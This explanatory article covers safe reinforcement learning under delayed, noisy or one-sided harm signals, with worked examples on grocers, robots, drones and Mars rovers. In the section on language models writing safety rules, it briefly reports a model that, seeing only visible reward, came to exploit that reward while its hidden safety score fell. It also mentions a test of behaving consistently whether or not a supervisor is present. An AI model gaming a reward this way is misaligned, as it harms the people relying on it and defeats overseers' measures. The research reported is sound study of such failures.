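# Learning which actions cause harm when the harm shows only after acting

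## Why harm seen only after acting is hard to learn from

Trial-and-error learning means choosing an action, observing what follows and choosing better next time. Engineers train robots and software this way, and it works well as long as mistakes do little damage. But a learner that can find out an action is harmful only by taking it has to cause some of the harm it should avoid, and it causes more if it finds out late or never.

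For example, an online grocer might use a program to decide whether to send a substitute for an out-of-stock item or leave the item out. The program is the learner. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation, and its reward is the number it is designed to maximize, such as the profit on the order. Occasionally a substitute contains something the customer is allergic to, and the customer falls ill. The profit doesn't reflect this, so the program needs a second observation, called the harm signal, to detect that an action did harm. A customer complaint could be this signal. Each substitute sent is an exposure, meaning one occasion on which the program takes a possibly harmful action.

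Theorists mostly use two models of a learner that discovers harm only after acting. In a bandit problem, the learner chooses repeatedly among the same actions and sees only the result of the one it chose, and its choice doesn't affect the next situation. In a Markov decision process, the action also affects the probability of each possible next state, so a bad choice can make later situations worse. A safety constraint is a limit on harm that the learner must respect while pursuing reward. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) uses the standard version, in which each action has an amount of harm as well as a reward, and the expected total harm in an episode (one run from start to finish) must stay under a fixed limit. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) describes an alternative with no separate constraint, in which harm is a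 hugely negative reward or a trap state that the learner can't leave. A separate limit allows harm and reward to be measured in different units, so a grocer, for example, doesn't have to express an allergic reaction as lost profit.

### Three defects of the harm signal

The grocer's complaints can be noisy, they can be late, and they come only if the program sent the substitute.

Noise has two forms. A customer may blame the substitute for an unrelated stomach bug, and a customer who does react may never write in. Yu and colleagues model something like the first, as do Xiong, Du and Huang (2023) in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, in which the learner sees the true harm plus a random error that averages out to zero. The uncertainty about an action's harm then shrinks with the square root of the number of tries, so halving it takes four times as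 many tries. Missing complaints are worse because they don't average out. If half the harmed customers never complain, a program that counts complaints will arrive at half the true rate, and more data will only make that estimate look more certain. The gravest harms are also hard to learn from because, as Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, the learner sees only whether a catastrophe occurred, not how probable it was, so a reckless choice that happened to end well looks the same as a safe one.

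Delay causes losses because the learner keeps acting while it waits for feedback. Theorists measure these losses as regret, the gap between what the learner achieved and what the best policy, or some reference policy, would have achieved. *Safe Portfolio Learning from Untrusted Predictions* (2026) cites a classic result in which a delay of d rounds multiplies regret by roughly √(d + 1). Because d counts rounds, the same number of days multiplies regret more for a learner that acts more often. For a grocer that sends 200 substitutes a day, a ten-day delay is 2,000 rounds, and the factor is about 45.

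A safety requirement further increases the regret caused by delay. *Prudent-Banker* (2026) considers bandit learners that must never fall far behind a known safe baseline, and proves that delay adds regret of order √(D/δ) in the worst case. D is the sum of all the delays, and δ is a floor on the probability with which the baseline takes each action. If that floor is 1%, the safety requirement multiplies the regret from delay by ten. The proof groups the actions into blocks and delays every result until its block has ended, so the learner must choose all the actions in a block before seeing any of their results.

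Engineers who control physical machines face the same problem. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026) notes that violations may show up long after the action that caused them, and favours a cumulative cost budget because it can still count them when they appear late. But the budget can't undo what the controller did in the meantime.

Sometimes harm is signalled as soon as it happens, but it happens some time after the action that led to it. Xiong and colleagues define a potentially unsafe state as one that looks fine but from which every available action has some chance of leading to an unsafe state, immediately or later. A car that enters a bend too fast is in such a state before it hits anything. A planner given the unsafe states and the possible transitions can work backwards to identify the potentially unsafe ones, but a new learner has neither.

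The remaining defect is one-sided feedback, which means that the learner finds out nothing about an action it doesn't take. Learning theorists call this the apple-tasting problem. *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) traces the name to a toy example by Helmbold and colleagues in the 1990s, set in a packaging plant. The learner judges each apple by its looks and finds out whether it is rotten only by tasting it. Spam filtering and hiring can have the same structure. In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026) give the example of a company that learns what a candidate is really like only by interviewing them.

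In the formal version, the learner can make two kinds of mistake, eating a bad apple and passing over a good one, and it finds out whether an apple was good only by eating it. *Apple Tasting* (2023) counts a set of candidate rules as learnable if the mistakes, as a share of all rounds, shrink towards zero. Many sets of rules are learnable in this sense. Devale and colleagues report that when some candidate rule fits the data perfectly and the environment picks the order of the apples, the number of mistakes over T rounds either stays constant, grows like √T or grows in proportion to T, depending on the set of rules. When the learner chooses which apple to judge next, they find a fourth possibility, growth no faster than a logarithm, so control over where to take the risk helps for some sets of rules.

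A learner that is too bold eats the bad apple and corrects itself, but one that is too cautious stops eating and gets no evidence that it was wrong. The classic remedy, which *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (2020) borrows from Helmbold and colleagues, is to taste a random selection of the apples that the learner predicts it shouldn't. In that paper, tasting only means requesting the correct label, which takes a little of an expert's time. For the grocer, the same remedy would mean occasionally sending nut biscuits to customers whom the program believes to be allergic.

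### Heaven or Hell

Deliberate tasting works only if the learner survives a bad apple. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem called Heaven or Hell, in which the learner has two actions and has tried neither. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, so it can't recover from a wrong choice.

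No algorithm can guarantee a better chance of reaching Heaven than a coin flip. Before it acts, the algorithm has seen nothing, so it picks the first of the two actions with the same probability x whichever one leads to Heaven. It therefore succeeds with probability x if the first action is the right one, and 1 − x if the second is. The smaller of these is at most one half, which a coin flip achieves. More computing power doesn't help, because there is no data yet to compute on. Doing nothing, if it were allowed, would avoid Hell, but the algorithm would give up Heaven and learn nothing about either.

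Most of learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that every error is recoverable. It may assume that the environment resets after each episode, that every state is reachable from every other, or that no single action can lose more than a fixed amount. Plaut and colleagues also describe a less obvious version, which judges the learner only against what it can still achieve from its present position. A learner in Hell passes that test because all its remaining actions are equally bad. These approaches don't suit catastrophes, meaning harms that nobody can repair or make up for later. Their example is a self-driving car, which can't compensate for a crash however well it drives afterwards.

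In real choices, people always have some prior information. Anyone who offers a stranger a nut biscuit has some idea of what nuts can do. That idea came from somewhere other than the learner's own trials, and the argument shows that it had to, because a learner always needs outside information when some errors can't be repaired.

In practice it tends to come from four sources:

- **Prior knowledge** is whatever the learner has about danger before its first action. It may be a list of allergens, a starting point known to be safe, or an assumption that similar situations have similar outcomes.
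- **Simulation** lets the learner make its mistakes in a model of the world, which engineers may build by hand or train from data (a world model).
- **Pre-screening** puts a person or a classifier between the proposed action and its execution.
- **Proxy signals** are observations that come sooner or more often than the harm itself, such as a customer asking for a refund an hour after delivery.

Simulators, proxy signals and pre-screening differ in how well they address Heaven or Hell. A simulator can reveal only the dangers that its builders or training data put into it. A proxy signal usually still requires the learner to act, so it shortens the wait for feedback but doesn't prevent the first exposure to harm. Pre-screening stops harmful actions before they are taken, except for the share it fails to catch (its miss rate).

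### Harms before the first alarm

When harms are bad but survivable, we can calculate how much damage occurs before the first warning. Suppose each action does harm with probability p, each harm is reported with probability q, the learner takes r actions a day, and a report takes d days to arrive.

Harms occur one after another, and each has the same chance q of being one that somebody reports. The average number up to and including the first reported harm is therefore 1/q, just as it takes six rolls of a die on average to get a six. The report then spends d days on its way. In that time the learner takes r·d further actions, of which p·r·d do harm on average. Hence:

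expected harms before the first alarm = 1/q + p·r·d

Suppose one substitute in a thousand makes a customer ill (p = 0.001), and half of those customers complain (q = 0.5). With 200 substitutes a day, the program takes 2,000 substitutes on average, or ten days, to cause a harm that a customer will report. The complaint takes another ten days to arrive, during which the program chooses 2,000 more substitutes. At one harm per thousand, the 4,000 substitutes cause 4 harms, which matches the sum 1/0.5 + 0.001 × 200 × 10 = 4.

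The first term doesn't depend on p, the danger of the action. A safer action postpones the first reported harm but doesn't reduce the number of unreported harms before it. If the grocer adds a check with a 10% miss rate, p falls to 0.0001, but the expected total falls only from 4 to 2.2, spread over about 110 days instead of 20. Speed affects only the second term. At 20,000 substitutes a day without the check, and with everything else unchanged, the expected total is 202.

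The value of q is rarely close to 1, even for serious harm. The robotaxi company Waymo cites an official US estimate that about 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, which would put q at 0.68 and the first term at about 1.5. The formula also assumes that the learner believes the first report and stops, so it gives too low a count for a learner who waits for more reports. A grocer who waits for three complaints before acting should expect 3/q + p·r·d = 8 harms.

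### What a clean record shows

If n independent trials produce no harm, then with 95% confidence the chance of harm per trial is below about 3/n. This bound is called the rule of three. It holds because, if the true chance were 3/n, all n trials would be harmless only about 5% of the time.

After 2,000 substitutes without a complaint, the grocer can put the rate of reported harm below 0.0015. Because only half of the harmed customers complain, the upper bound on the rate of harm is 0.003, three times the true rate in the example. Complaints take ten days to arrive, so the grocer can't set this bound until day 20.

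Rare harms require a very large n. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026), from the US road safety agency, puts the American death rate in 2025 at 1.10 per 100 million vehicle miles. To show with 95% confidence that its driverless cars do no worse, a company would need to log about 273 million miles without a death. RAND researchers made the same kind of calculation in 2016 using a death rate of 1.09 and got 275 million miles, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. That distance looked out of reach at the time. Fortune (2016) quoted one of the researchers as saying that no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles.

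Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, so that distance is now within reach. The bound also requires that nobody died, and a single death would raise the required distance to about 430 million miles. Rates of milder harm can be checked over far fewer miles. By Waymo's figures, human drivers in its cities have about 0.21 crashes causing serious injury or worse per million miles, so 14 million miles without such a crash would be enough to show a rate no higher than that. Waymo reports 95% fewer of these crashes than the human benchmark.

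The rule also requires past trials to resemble future ones, and driving more miles doesn't ensure that. Waymo's comparison covers surface streets. In November 2026, the company paused driverless freeway rides across the United States after repeated incidents in construction zones led California's regulators to step in (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). A very good average on city streets had given no upper bound on the risk in a freeway construction zone.

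### Limits on the average and limits on every episode

Averages cause trouble in the safety constraint too. Suppose the grocer allows two expected harms a week, and the program alternates weekly between a policy with four expected harms and one with none. Yu and colleagues note that learning algorithms do oscillate like this in practice, and they distinguish three ways of scoring it. The first adds up the signed violations, +2 and −2, and gets zero, so the program counts as within the limit even though its expected harm is double the limit every other week. The second adds up only the excesses, so the program scores 2 every two weeks. The third requires every week to stay within the limit.

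Only the third suits a setting in which one violation is already serious, and a learner that starts with no knowledge can't satisfy it, because its first policy may exceed the budget. Yu and colleagues give the learner a baseline policy with a known expected cost below the budget. The learner tries a new policy only when a deliberately pessimistic estimate of its cost is still within the budget. Their bound on regret is inversely proportional to the gap between the budget and the baseline's cost, so halving that gap doubles the bound.

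Even this limit applies to expected harm, and within an episode many steps that do little harm can offset one that does a lot. Xiong and colleagues count the violation at each step separately, with no offsetting. They also don't assume any known safe action, which makes zero violation impossible. Their algorithm's total violation grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, and they prove that no algorithm can improve on that rate. Over a run a hundred times as long, total violation rises about tenfold, while the average per step falls to about a tenth. That may be tolerable when the harm is a dent or a refund. For catastrophes, the 2024 paper by Plaut and colleagues sets a harder target, which is that the total chance of catastrophe over the whole run should go to zero, not just the average per step.

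## Robots and language agents that learn from their own failures

A robot that learns to walk by trial and error finds out which movements are dangerous by falling. Each fall is a clear signal that comes within moments of the mistake, and the robot can usually get up and try again. Falls are therefore a good way to measure how much harm a learner has to do before it knows what to avoid, and how far engineers can reduce that harm.

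### One harm for each dangerous action

The number of times a learner tries unsafe actions is easiest to calculate in a bandit problem where some actions never do harm and the others each do harm with a fixed probability. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) studies a learner that permanently drops an action the first time it does harm, and so never drops a safe one. An action that does harm with probability μ takes 1/μ tries on average to do so for the first time. The expected total number of tries of unsafe actions is therefore at most the sum of 1/μ over those actions, however long the learner runs.

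Suppose two of ten actions are unsafe, and each does harm one time in ten. The learner then takes an unsafe action at most 20 times on average. If it picks at random among the actions it has left, it finds both unsafe ones within 108 rounds on average. It does harm only twice, because it never repeats an action that has done harm. If half of all harms went unreported, as with the grocer's customers, the expected number of harms would be four.

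Learning to avoid unsafe actions causes more harm when the designer tolerates a small risk, because one harm no longer proves that an action is over the limit. Castellano and colleagues use a statistical test that keeps a running score for each action and drops the action once the evidence against it is strong enough. Suppose the limit is a 1% chance of harm, and the learner should have at most a 5% chance of wrongly dropping an action whose risk is 0.5%. Under their bound, the learner can then try each unsafe action about 1,540 times, causing about 15 harms if the action's true risk is just over 1%.

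Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, apply the one-strike rule to each combination of situation and action. Whenever an action turns out to be catastrophic, their program stores the situation and the action in a table and from then on blocks that action in that situation. This kind of block is called a shield. Entries stay in the table, whereas a neural network that trains on new experience may lose what it learned from old catastrophes.

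In a grid world where some tiles may be covered in lava, the shielded learner never repeated a mistake and found the best route, while every unshielded learner repeated at least one mistake within 200 episodes. Ten learners sharing one table reached the best policy about ten times faster than ten learners with separate tables, and made fewer mistakes as a group. A fleet of cars could also share a table, so that after one car had an accident, all the others would avoid the same mistake.

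But the first accident of each kind still happens, and there may be very many kinds. The grid world has about 2 × 10²⁵ possible arrangements of lava, and the experimenters deliberately made it impossible to generalize from one to another. The method also requires that situations be distinct and repeatable, that catastrophes be few enough to store, and that the agent learn immediately which action caused the harm. A walking robot doesn't fully meet any of these conditions. It is never in exactly the same posture twice, and the step that caused a fall may have come well before it.

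### How a safety critic carries a failure back in time

A safety critic is a program, usually a neural network, that estimates how likely an action is to lead to failure later on. It learns from this equation:

Q(s, a) = c + (1 − c) · γ · E[Q(s′, a′)]

Q(s, a) is the danger of taking action a in state s. The number c is 1 if the action leads immediately to failure and 0 otherwise. The next state and action are s′ and a′, and E means the average over what might happen. The discount γ, which is slightly below 1, makes later failures count for less.

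If γ = 0.9 and a robot stumbles, tips and falls, the last action before the fall has c = 1, so the second term vanishes and the action's danger is 1. The action before that has c = 0, so its danger is 0.9 times that of the next action, or 0.9. One step earlier, the danger is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. These figures assume that each action always leads to the next. If an action led to the last action before the fall only half the time and to firm ground otherwise, its danger would be 0.45.

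The robot then rejects any action whose danger exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5 and γ = 0.9, it rejects actions that lead to a fall within six further steps, because 0.9⁶ is about 0.53 and 0.9⁷ is about 0.48. For a robot that makes 50 decisions a second, six steps take 0.12 seconds. Raising γ to 0.99 extends the warning to 68 steps, or about 1.4 seconds.

The critic turns the states before a failure into a proxy signal. Once a few falls have shown that a certain lean is dangerous, the robot gets a warning each time it leans that way and doesn't have to fall again to learn from it. Because the critic is a network, it also gives similar values to similar leans, which a table can't do. Engineers can rerun the calculation on stored experience as often as they like. This takes computing time but doesn't require any more falls.

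*Learning to be Safe* (2020) trains the critic first, then uses it to limit the robot's actions while the robot learns new tasks. In simulated control problems, this led to substantially fewer failures during learning than earlier methods did. *Recovery RL* (2020) trains its critic on data collected beforehand. When the danger gets too high, a second policy takes over solely to return the robot to safety. The trade-off between successes and violations was 2 to 20 times better than with earlier methods in six simulated settings, and three times better on a physical robot that had to avoid obstacles using camera images. Both designs still require someone to supply the failures from which the critic learns, either in a practice phase or in the earlier data.

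### Why some critics overestimate danger on purpose

A critic makes errors, and the threshold tends to let through actions whose danger the critic has underestimated. Suppose every action available to a robot has a true danger of 0.10 and the threshold is 0.05. An accurate critic would reject them all. If the critic's estimates are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, only the actions it has underestimated get through. The errors are likely to be largest for unfamiliar actions, which a learner that explores keeps proposing. *Learning to be Safe* names such unfamiliar cases as an open problem for its own critic.

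In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) train a critic to err towards overestimating danger, because an underestimate may destroy a robot, while an overestimate loses some progress on the task. They prove an upper limit on the probability of catastrophic failure at every round of training, not just at the end.

A conservative critic slows the robot's improvement, but Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that in the long run their method converges no more slowly, up to constant factors, than ordinary reinforcement learning. One-sided feedback is still a problem, because the robot never tries the harmless actions that its critic wrongly rejects. The critic therefore needs some way to become less conservative as data comes in.

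### Counting falls

*SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) measures success mainly by the number of falls during training. It uses three simulated robots: HalfCheetah, which runs in two dimensions; the four-legged Ant; and a model of Unitree's four-legged Go1. The learner has control while the robot's height and tilt are close to what they are when it stands upright. Outside that safe region, a separate controller takes over and tries to bring the robot back. The safe region starts small and grows during training.

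Handing control to the recovery controller complicates learning because PPO (proximal policy optimization), the standard algorithm on which SafeExplorer builds, assumes that the learner chose every action in its data. If the recovery controller chose some of them, PPO updates the learner's policy incorrectly. SafeExplorer therefore leaves the recovery controller's actions out when it adjusts the policy, but still counts the rewards that followed from them. It also trains the learner to imitate the recovery controller, but only in cases where the recovery succeeded.

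Each method trained ten times on each robot, for 8 million steps on HalfCheetah and Ant and 16 million on Go1. These are the average numbers of falls over the whole of training:

| Method | HalfCheetah | Ant | Go1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with no safety measures | 3,899 | 37,600 | 17,458 |
| *Recovery RL*, adapted to PPO | 1,298 | 51,987 | 1,753 |
| CPO (constrained) | 17 | 838 | 37,364 |
| PPO-Lagrangian (constrained) | 9 | 3,586 | 12,859 |
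| SafeExplorer | 15 | 866 | 830 |

SafeExplorer had about 255, 43 and 21 times fewer falls than plain PPO. The constrained methods, which were meant to average at most 0.05 falls per episode, did as well or better on HalfCheetah, where staying upright is easy. On Go1, CPO ended up averaging 0.96 falls per episode, about 19 times its limit, and fell more often than PPO, which had no limit. On Ant, CPO fell about as often as SafeExplorer but earned less than half the reward.

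Daneshmand and colleagues also counted the falls before a robot first reached a fixed level of performance and held it. On Ant, SafeExplorer took 24 falls and reached that level in all ten runs, while none of the methods they compared it with reached it in any run. On Go1 it took 154 falls, also succeeding in all ten runs. On HalfCheetah it took about 27 falls but succeeded in only three of ten runs. Most of Ant's 866 falls therefore came after the robot had reached that level, while the region where it had to manage alone was still growing.

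These numbers exclude the falls that occurred while training the recovery controller, before SafeExplorer began: 168 on HalfCheetah, 17,723 on Ant and 5,469 on Go1. Counting them shrinks the advantage over PPO from 255 to 21.3 times on HalfCheetah, from 43 to 2.0 on Ant and from 21 to 2.8 on Go1. A laboratory can reuse the controller, and over 40 training runs the advantage on Ant rises again to 29 times. It can also do the early training in a padded rig, where falls do less damage. Much of the advantage therefore comes from moving falls to a safer setting, which is useful but doesn't prevent them.

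A poor recovery controller can be worse than none. In a side experiment with a two-legged robot, weak controllers led to about three times as many falls as plain PPO. The researchers suggest testing a controller on states where the robot is about to fall before using it in training.

All these falls happened in simulation, and the paper doesn't present them as evidence of safety on hardware. A real robot may slip in ways that the simulator doesn't reproduce, and 16 million steps is a lot for a physical robot.

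### What one bit can teach

*Arrive and Survive* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) presents Safe-CRL, a method whose only safety information is one bit indicating that the episode ended in a failure, such as a fall or a collision. The method receives no graded costs and has no recovery controller.

Safe-CRL corrects an error in contrastive reinforcement learning, an existing method that teaches a robot to reach goals by treating the places it reached as if they had been its goals. The existing method ignores how long the robot survived, so a robot that dives at the goal and falls over gets as much credit as one that arrives and stays standing.

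The correction uses survival mass, which is 1 − γᴸ if the robot survives L further states after an action. With γ = 0.99, that is about 0.10 for a robot that survives 10 states and 0.99 for one that survives 500. The safety critic's value for the same action is γᴸ, so survival mass is 1 minus that value. But a critic blocks actions whose value is above a threshold, while Safe-CRL adds the logarithm of the survival mass to each action's score, which heavily penalizes actions that quickly lead to failure.

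Li and colleagues tested it on 12 simulated tasks with wheeled, four-legged and humanoid robots, in episodes of up to 1,000 steps. Average survival time rose in all 12. On the task Humanoid Big Pitfall, where the robot must walk around hazards without falling, survival time rose from 112 steps to 647, and time spent at the goal rose from 8 steps to 474. The robots also became somewhat more cautious, reaching the goal in fewer episodes than before in five of the tasks.

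One bit per episode is therefore enough to teach fairly complex avoidance, such as detours around pits and recovery from near-falls. The paper measures how well the robots survive but does not count failures during training, so it does not show how many falls this learning takes. The final policies are far from safe. On the plain walking task, the humanoid survived an average of 386 out of 1,000 steps.

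### One verdict for a whole drive

A fall or collision shows roughly when something went wrong, but a person who calls a recorded drive unsafe may not say which moment made it unsafe. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) presents RLSF, a method that uses such judgments. An evaluator sees a whole run or a segment of one and marks it unsafe if any moment in it was unsafe.

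RLSF gives every moment the label of the run it came from and trains a classifier on those labels. Multiplying the chances that each moment was safe would give a number too small for stable training on long runs. If each of 1,000 moments is 99% likely to be safe, the product is about 0.00004. With RLSF's method, every unsafe moment is labeled correctly, because it makes its whole run unsafe, but many safe moments are labeled unsafe because something bad happened elsewhere in the run.

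With enough runs, most of the errors disappear. Suppose a car passes a junction on 100 drives, and the evaluator marked 30 of them unsafe because of something that happened elsewhere. The classifier estimates that the junction is 70% safe and, with a cut-off at one half, classes it as safe. Now suppose a slip road usually leads to a reckless overtaking manoeuvre, and appears in 60 unsafe drives and 40 safe ones. The classifier marks the slip road as dangerous, although nothing bad happens there. The learned costs are therefore too high on average, never too low, and Chirra and colleagues prove that a policy that meets the safety limit under the learned costs also meets it under the true costs. The proof assumes that the evaluator is right and has seen enough of every state.

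In 7 of 11 benchmark tasks, RLSF performed at least about 80% as well as the best run of a learner that knew the true costs. The costs it learned with a simple point-shaped robot also worked for training a four-legged one, with no new feedback.

In four of the benchmark tasks and in the driving simulations, verdicts on whole runs weren't enough, and the evaluator had to label every state. The untrained driver was so unsafe that every long segment would have counted as unsafe, so the labels would have carried no information. The evaluator was a script with access to the true costs, so nobody yet knows how well RLSF works with human evaluators who are inconsistent or miss things.

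### Language models that write their own safety rules

Robots need thousands of episodes partly because they start with little knowledge. In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, Gallego (2026) gave the same kind of signal to large language models. In his method, EPO-Safe, a model plans and carries out a few episodes of a task and receives a one-bit warning at each dangerous step. It then writes a short list of rules meant to avoid the warnings. The model's weights don't change, and only the rules carry over to the next round.

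He tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on five small grid worlds and five text scenarios about office and software work, such as a database migration. In one grid world, a box blocks the way to the goal. Pushing it straight down is quickest but leaves it stuck in a corner, which incurs a point penalty that the model never sees. After one round, Claude correctly wrote that entering the box's square from the north was dangerous and entering from the west was safe.

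Both models found safe behaviour in most of the tasks within one or two rounds, which Gallego puts at 5 to 15 episodes. In one full set of grid-world runs with Claude, all 11 warnings across the five worlds came in the first round. But in a boat-racing world, one of the three Gemini runs still had 26 warnings in its last round.

A version that saw only the visible reward often got worse as it reflected. In the boat race, Claude first went the right way round, but its reflections led it to exploit the reward, and its hidden score fell from 20 to −10 in two rounds.

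Gallego also added false alarms. When half of all harmless steps set off a warning, Claude's average hidden score fell by only 15%. Claude started from the premise that warnings might be unreliable, and it learned to rely only on those that recurred for the same action in the same place. Losses ranged from none in two worlds to 59% in one where the model had to behave the same way whether or not a supervisor was present. In the boat race, a false-alarm rate of 5% lowered the score more than a rate of 50%, possibly because occasional false warnings were more believable than frequent ones.

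False alarms are easier for a model to handle than missed warnings, because it can compare a false alarm with other episodes, while a missed warning leaves it nothing to compare. Gallego expects missed warnings to be worse, but in his test every real danger triggered a warning, and warnings always came immediately. The test therefore left out missed and late warnings, two of the main defects of real harm signals.

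The models' training data certainly included text about mazes, traps and safety, and may have included these very puzzles, since the five grid worlds come from a benchmark published in 2017. Prior knowledge wasn't enough by itself, because the same models without warnings kept choosing the unsafe route in several of the worlds. When Gallego gave the models only a minimal description of how a world worked, they couldn't come up with other routes, and the warnings didn't help. Most likely, the models already had a good stock of possible rules and used the warnings to choose among them. It is still unknown whether they could learn as fast about a danger unlike anything in their training data.

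### Where one failure is too many

There is a good case for accepting some harm. Castellano and colleagues prove that a learner can find every unsafe action after a finite expected number of rounds, and that its expected exposure to harm has a fixed limit. A learner that runs for years spreads that limited harm over a growing number of safe decisions, and a fleet can spread it further. Avoiding risk can also keep a learner from doing its task. In the lava world, the two most risk-averse learners had the lowest rates of mistakes because they had almost stopped moving, and they hardly ever reached the goal.

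The proof extends to Markov decision processes, where an unsafe action may cause damage several steps later. If the damage can take up to L steps to appear, the bound on the expected number of samples is proportional to L + 1. This bound is finite but can be large. With 100 states, four actions, a delay of up to five steps and a probability of at least one in ten for every possible outcome, it is about 144,000 samples, though Castellano and colleagues acknowledge that it is loose. The proof also assumes that the learner can try any action in any state at any time, which is easy to arrange in a simulator but impossible on a street.

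Who bears the harm also matters. A robot that falls in a laboratory damages equipment whose owner chose to run the experiment and benefits from what the robot learns. If the same robot falls on a passer-by, that person may be badly hurt and gains nothing from what it learns. Castellano and colleagues say that a learner without a model of its environment can't avoid unsafe events during training. Even in their best case, it has to cause harm once with each dangerous action to identify it. That is acceptable when the harm is a dented leg or a misplaced box in a grid world. But if an action can kill someone, the learner needs to know about the danger before its first try, because the first signal would be a death.

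## Robots that start from settings known to be safe

A learner can avoid even the first harm if it starts from settings known to be safe and can reliably judge which similar settings are also safe. Engineers use this approach to tune controllers, the programs that turn a robot's sensor readings into commands. A controller usually has a few adjustable numbers, and a bad combination can crash the robot. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, tuned two such numbers on a small four-rotor drone. The numbers set how strongly the drone responds to its distance from the target and to its speed. The drone flew badly but stably with the starting combination, and the task was to find a better combination without trying an unstable one.

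To do this, they adapted SafeOpt, an algorithm that Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) presented in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*. SafeOpt needs a measurement of how close the robot came to harm, such as its margin (the distance above a safety threshold), not just whether it fell. For the drone, they used a flight performance score as a proxy for stability, which works because unstable controllers usually score much lower than stable ones.

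### How far one safe test reaches

Suppose that a setting has a measured margin of 0.6, and that the margin changes by at most 2 for each unit by which the setting changes. Moving 0.3 away can then reduce the margin by at most 0.6, so every setting within 0.3 is safe. If noise means that the true margin may be 0.2 lower than the measured one, the learner can count on only 0.4, and the distance shrinks to 0.2. In general:

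safe distance = (measured margin − uncertainty) / maximum rate of change

Mathematicians call the maximum rate of change a Lipschitz constant. Doctors who start a drug at a low dose and raise it in steps assume a similar limit, as do some algorithms that ask for help when a situation is unlike earlier ones.

The learner can next test a setting 0.2 away. If the measured margin there is 0.5, settings up to 0.15 farther out are safe too. If it is 0.2 or less, the test doesn't show that any new settings are safe. Measuring the original setting four times halves the uncertainty to 0.1, which extends the distance known to be safe around it from 0.2 to 0.25. This method partly overcomes one-sided feedback, since each safe test also gives information about settings that the learner hasn't tried.

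### How SafeOpt chooses what to test

SafeOpt estimates the margin at every setting with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that treats the unknown curve as a random smooth one. The engineer chooses a kernel, a formula for how closely the margins at two settings are related, given the distance between them. After some tests, the model gives each setting a best estimate μ and a standard deviation σ, which is small near tested settings and grows with distance from them. The confidence bounds are μ − βσ and μ + βσ, where β must be large enough that the true curve lies between the bounds everywhere with high probability. For example, if μ = 0.6, σ = 0.1 and β = 2, the bounds are 0.4 and 0.8.

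Each round then has four steps:

1. SafeOpt certifies every setting that is close enough to an already certified one, given the lower bound there. A lower bound of 0.4 certifies settings up to 0.2 away.
2. It looks for certified settings that might enlarge the safe set. An upper bound of 0.8 means that a good result could certify settings up to 0.4 away, so the setting qualifies if anything within 0.4 is still uncertified.
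3. It looks for certified settings that might be the best, meaning those whose upper bound is at least as high as the highest lower bound.
4. From these two groups, it tests the setting with the widest gap between its bounds, then updates the model.

Enlarging the safe set has to be a separate goal from finding the best setting. Sui and colleagues also tried a simpler rule that always tested the certified setting with the highest upper bound on its score. It sometimes got stuck at a local optimum because it never tested the low-scoring settings at the edge of the safe set that would have let it certify better ones as safe.

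Sui and colleagues prove that, if the assumptions hold, SafeOpt tests only safe settings with high probability, and after a finite number of tests finds one nearly as good as the best it can safely reach. They also ran it on recorded data, including 943 customers' ratings of 1,682 movies, where a recommendation counted as unsafe if the customer's rating was below the overall average. An ordinary algorithm soon made unsafe recommendations, while SafeOpt made them very rarely.

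### Thirty flights

Berkenkamp and colleagues gave the drone 10,000 combinations of settings, deliberately including some that were certain to crash it. On each flight it had five seconds to move one metre. The first three tests stayed close to the starting combination, later ones spread out to enlarge the safe set, and the last ones refined the best region. After 30 flights the drone moved faster and more smoothly, and no combination it tried had scored below the threshold. Ordinary Bayesian optimization uses the same kind of model without a safety limit, and would have started with an unstable combination because the model was most uncertain there.

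The threshold had to be lower than the starting controller's own performance, because without a margin the method couldn't certify any neighbouring settings as safe. The researchers also simplified the method by dropping the maximum rate of change, certifying settings directly from the model's lower bound, and fixing β at 2 instead of calculating it. Thirty flights without a safety violation are weak evidence that these shortcuts are safe. Even if the flights had been independent, the rule of three would only put the rate of unsafe flights below about 10%.

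### Why the learner must be able to get back

Each flight was a separate trial, so a safe combination of settings couldn't leave the drone stuck. But a robot that moves through a landscape can reach a safe place and have no safe way back. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) extended SafeOpt to sequences of actions. Its algorithm, SafeMDP, enters a state only if the state is safe and there are safe paths to it and back.

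A crater's floor may be flat and harmless, but if its walls are too steep to climb, a rover that drives in can't leave without an unsafe move. Requiring a safe way back keeps the rover out of such places.

Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP in simulation, using real elevation data from a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars with a crater in one corner. The rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, but the researchers set the limit at 25 to be cautious. In 525 rounds, SafeMDP explored over 80% of the area it could safely reach without attempting an unsafe move. A version without the return rule quickly reached a place with no safe path to its next target. Another version kept the return rule but ignored slopes and treated every place as reachable. It crossed the edge of the crater and eventually attempted an unsafe move.

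The rover knew in advance where each move would lead, which a real rover might not, and only the heights were unknown. Turchetta and colleagues also had to tune the terrain model's parameters to make exploration both safe and reasonably fast, but a rover on unfamiliar ground needs good parameters before its first move.

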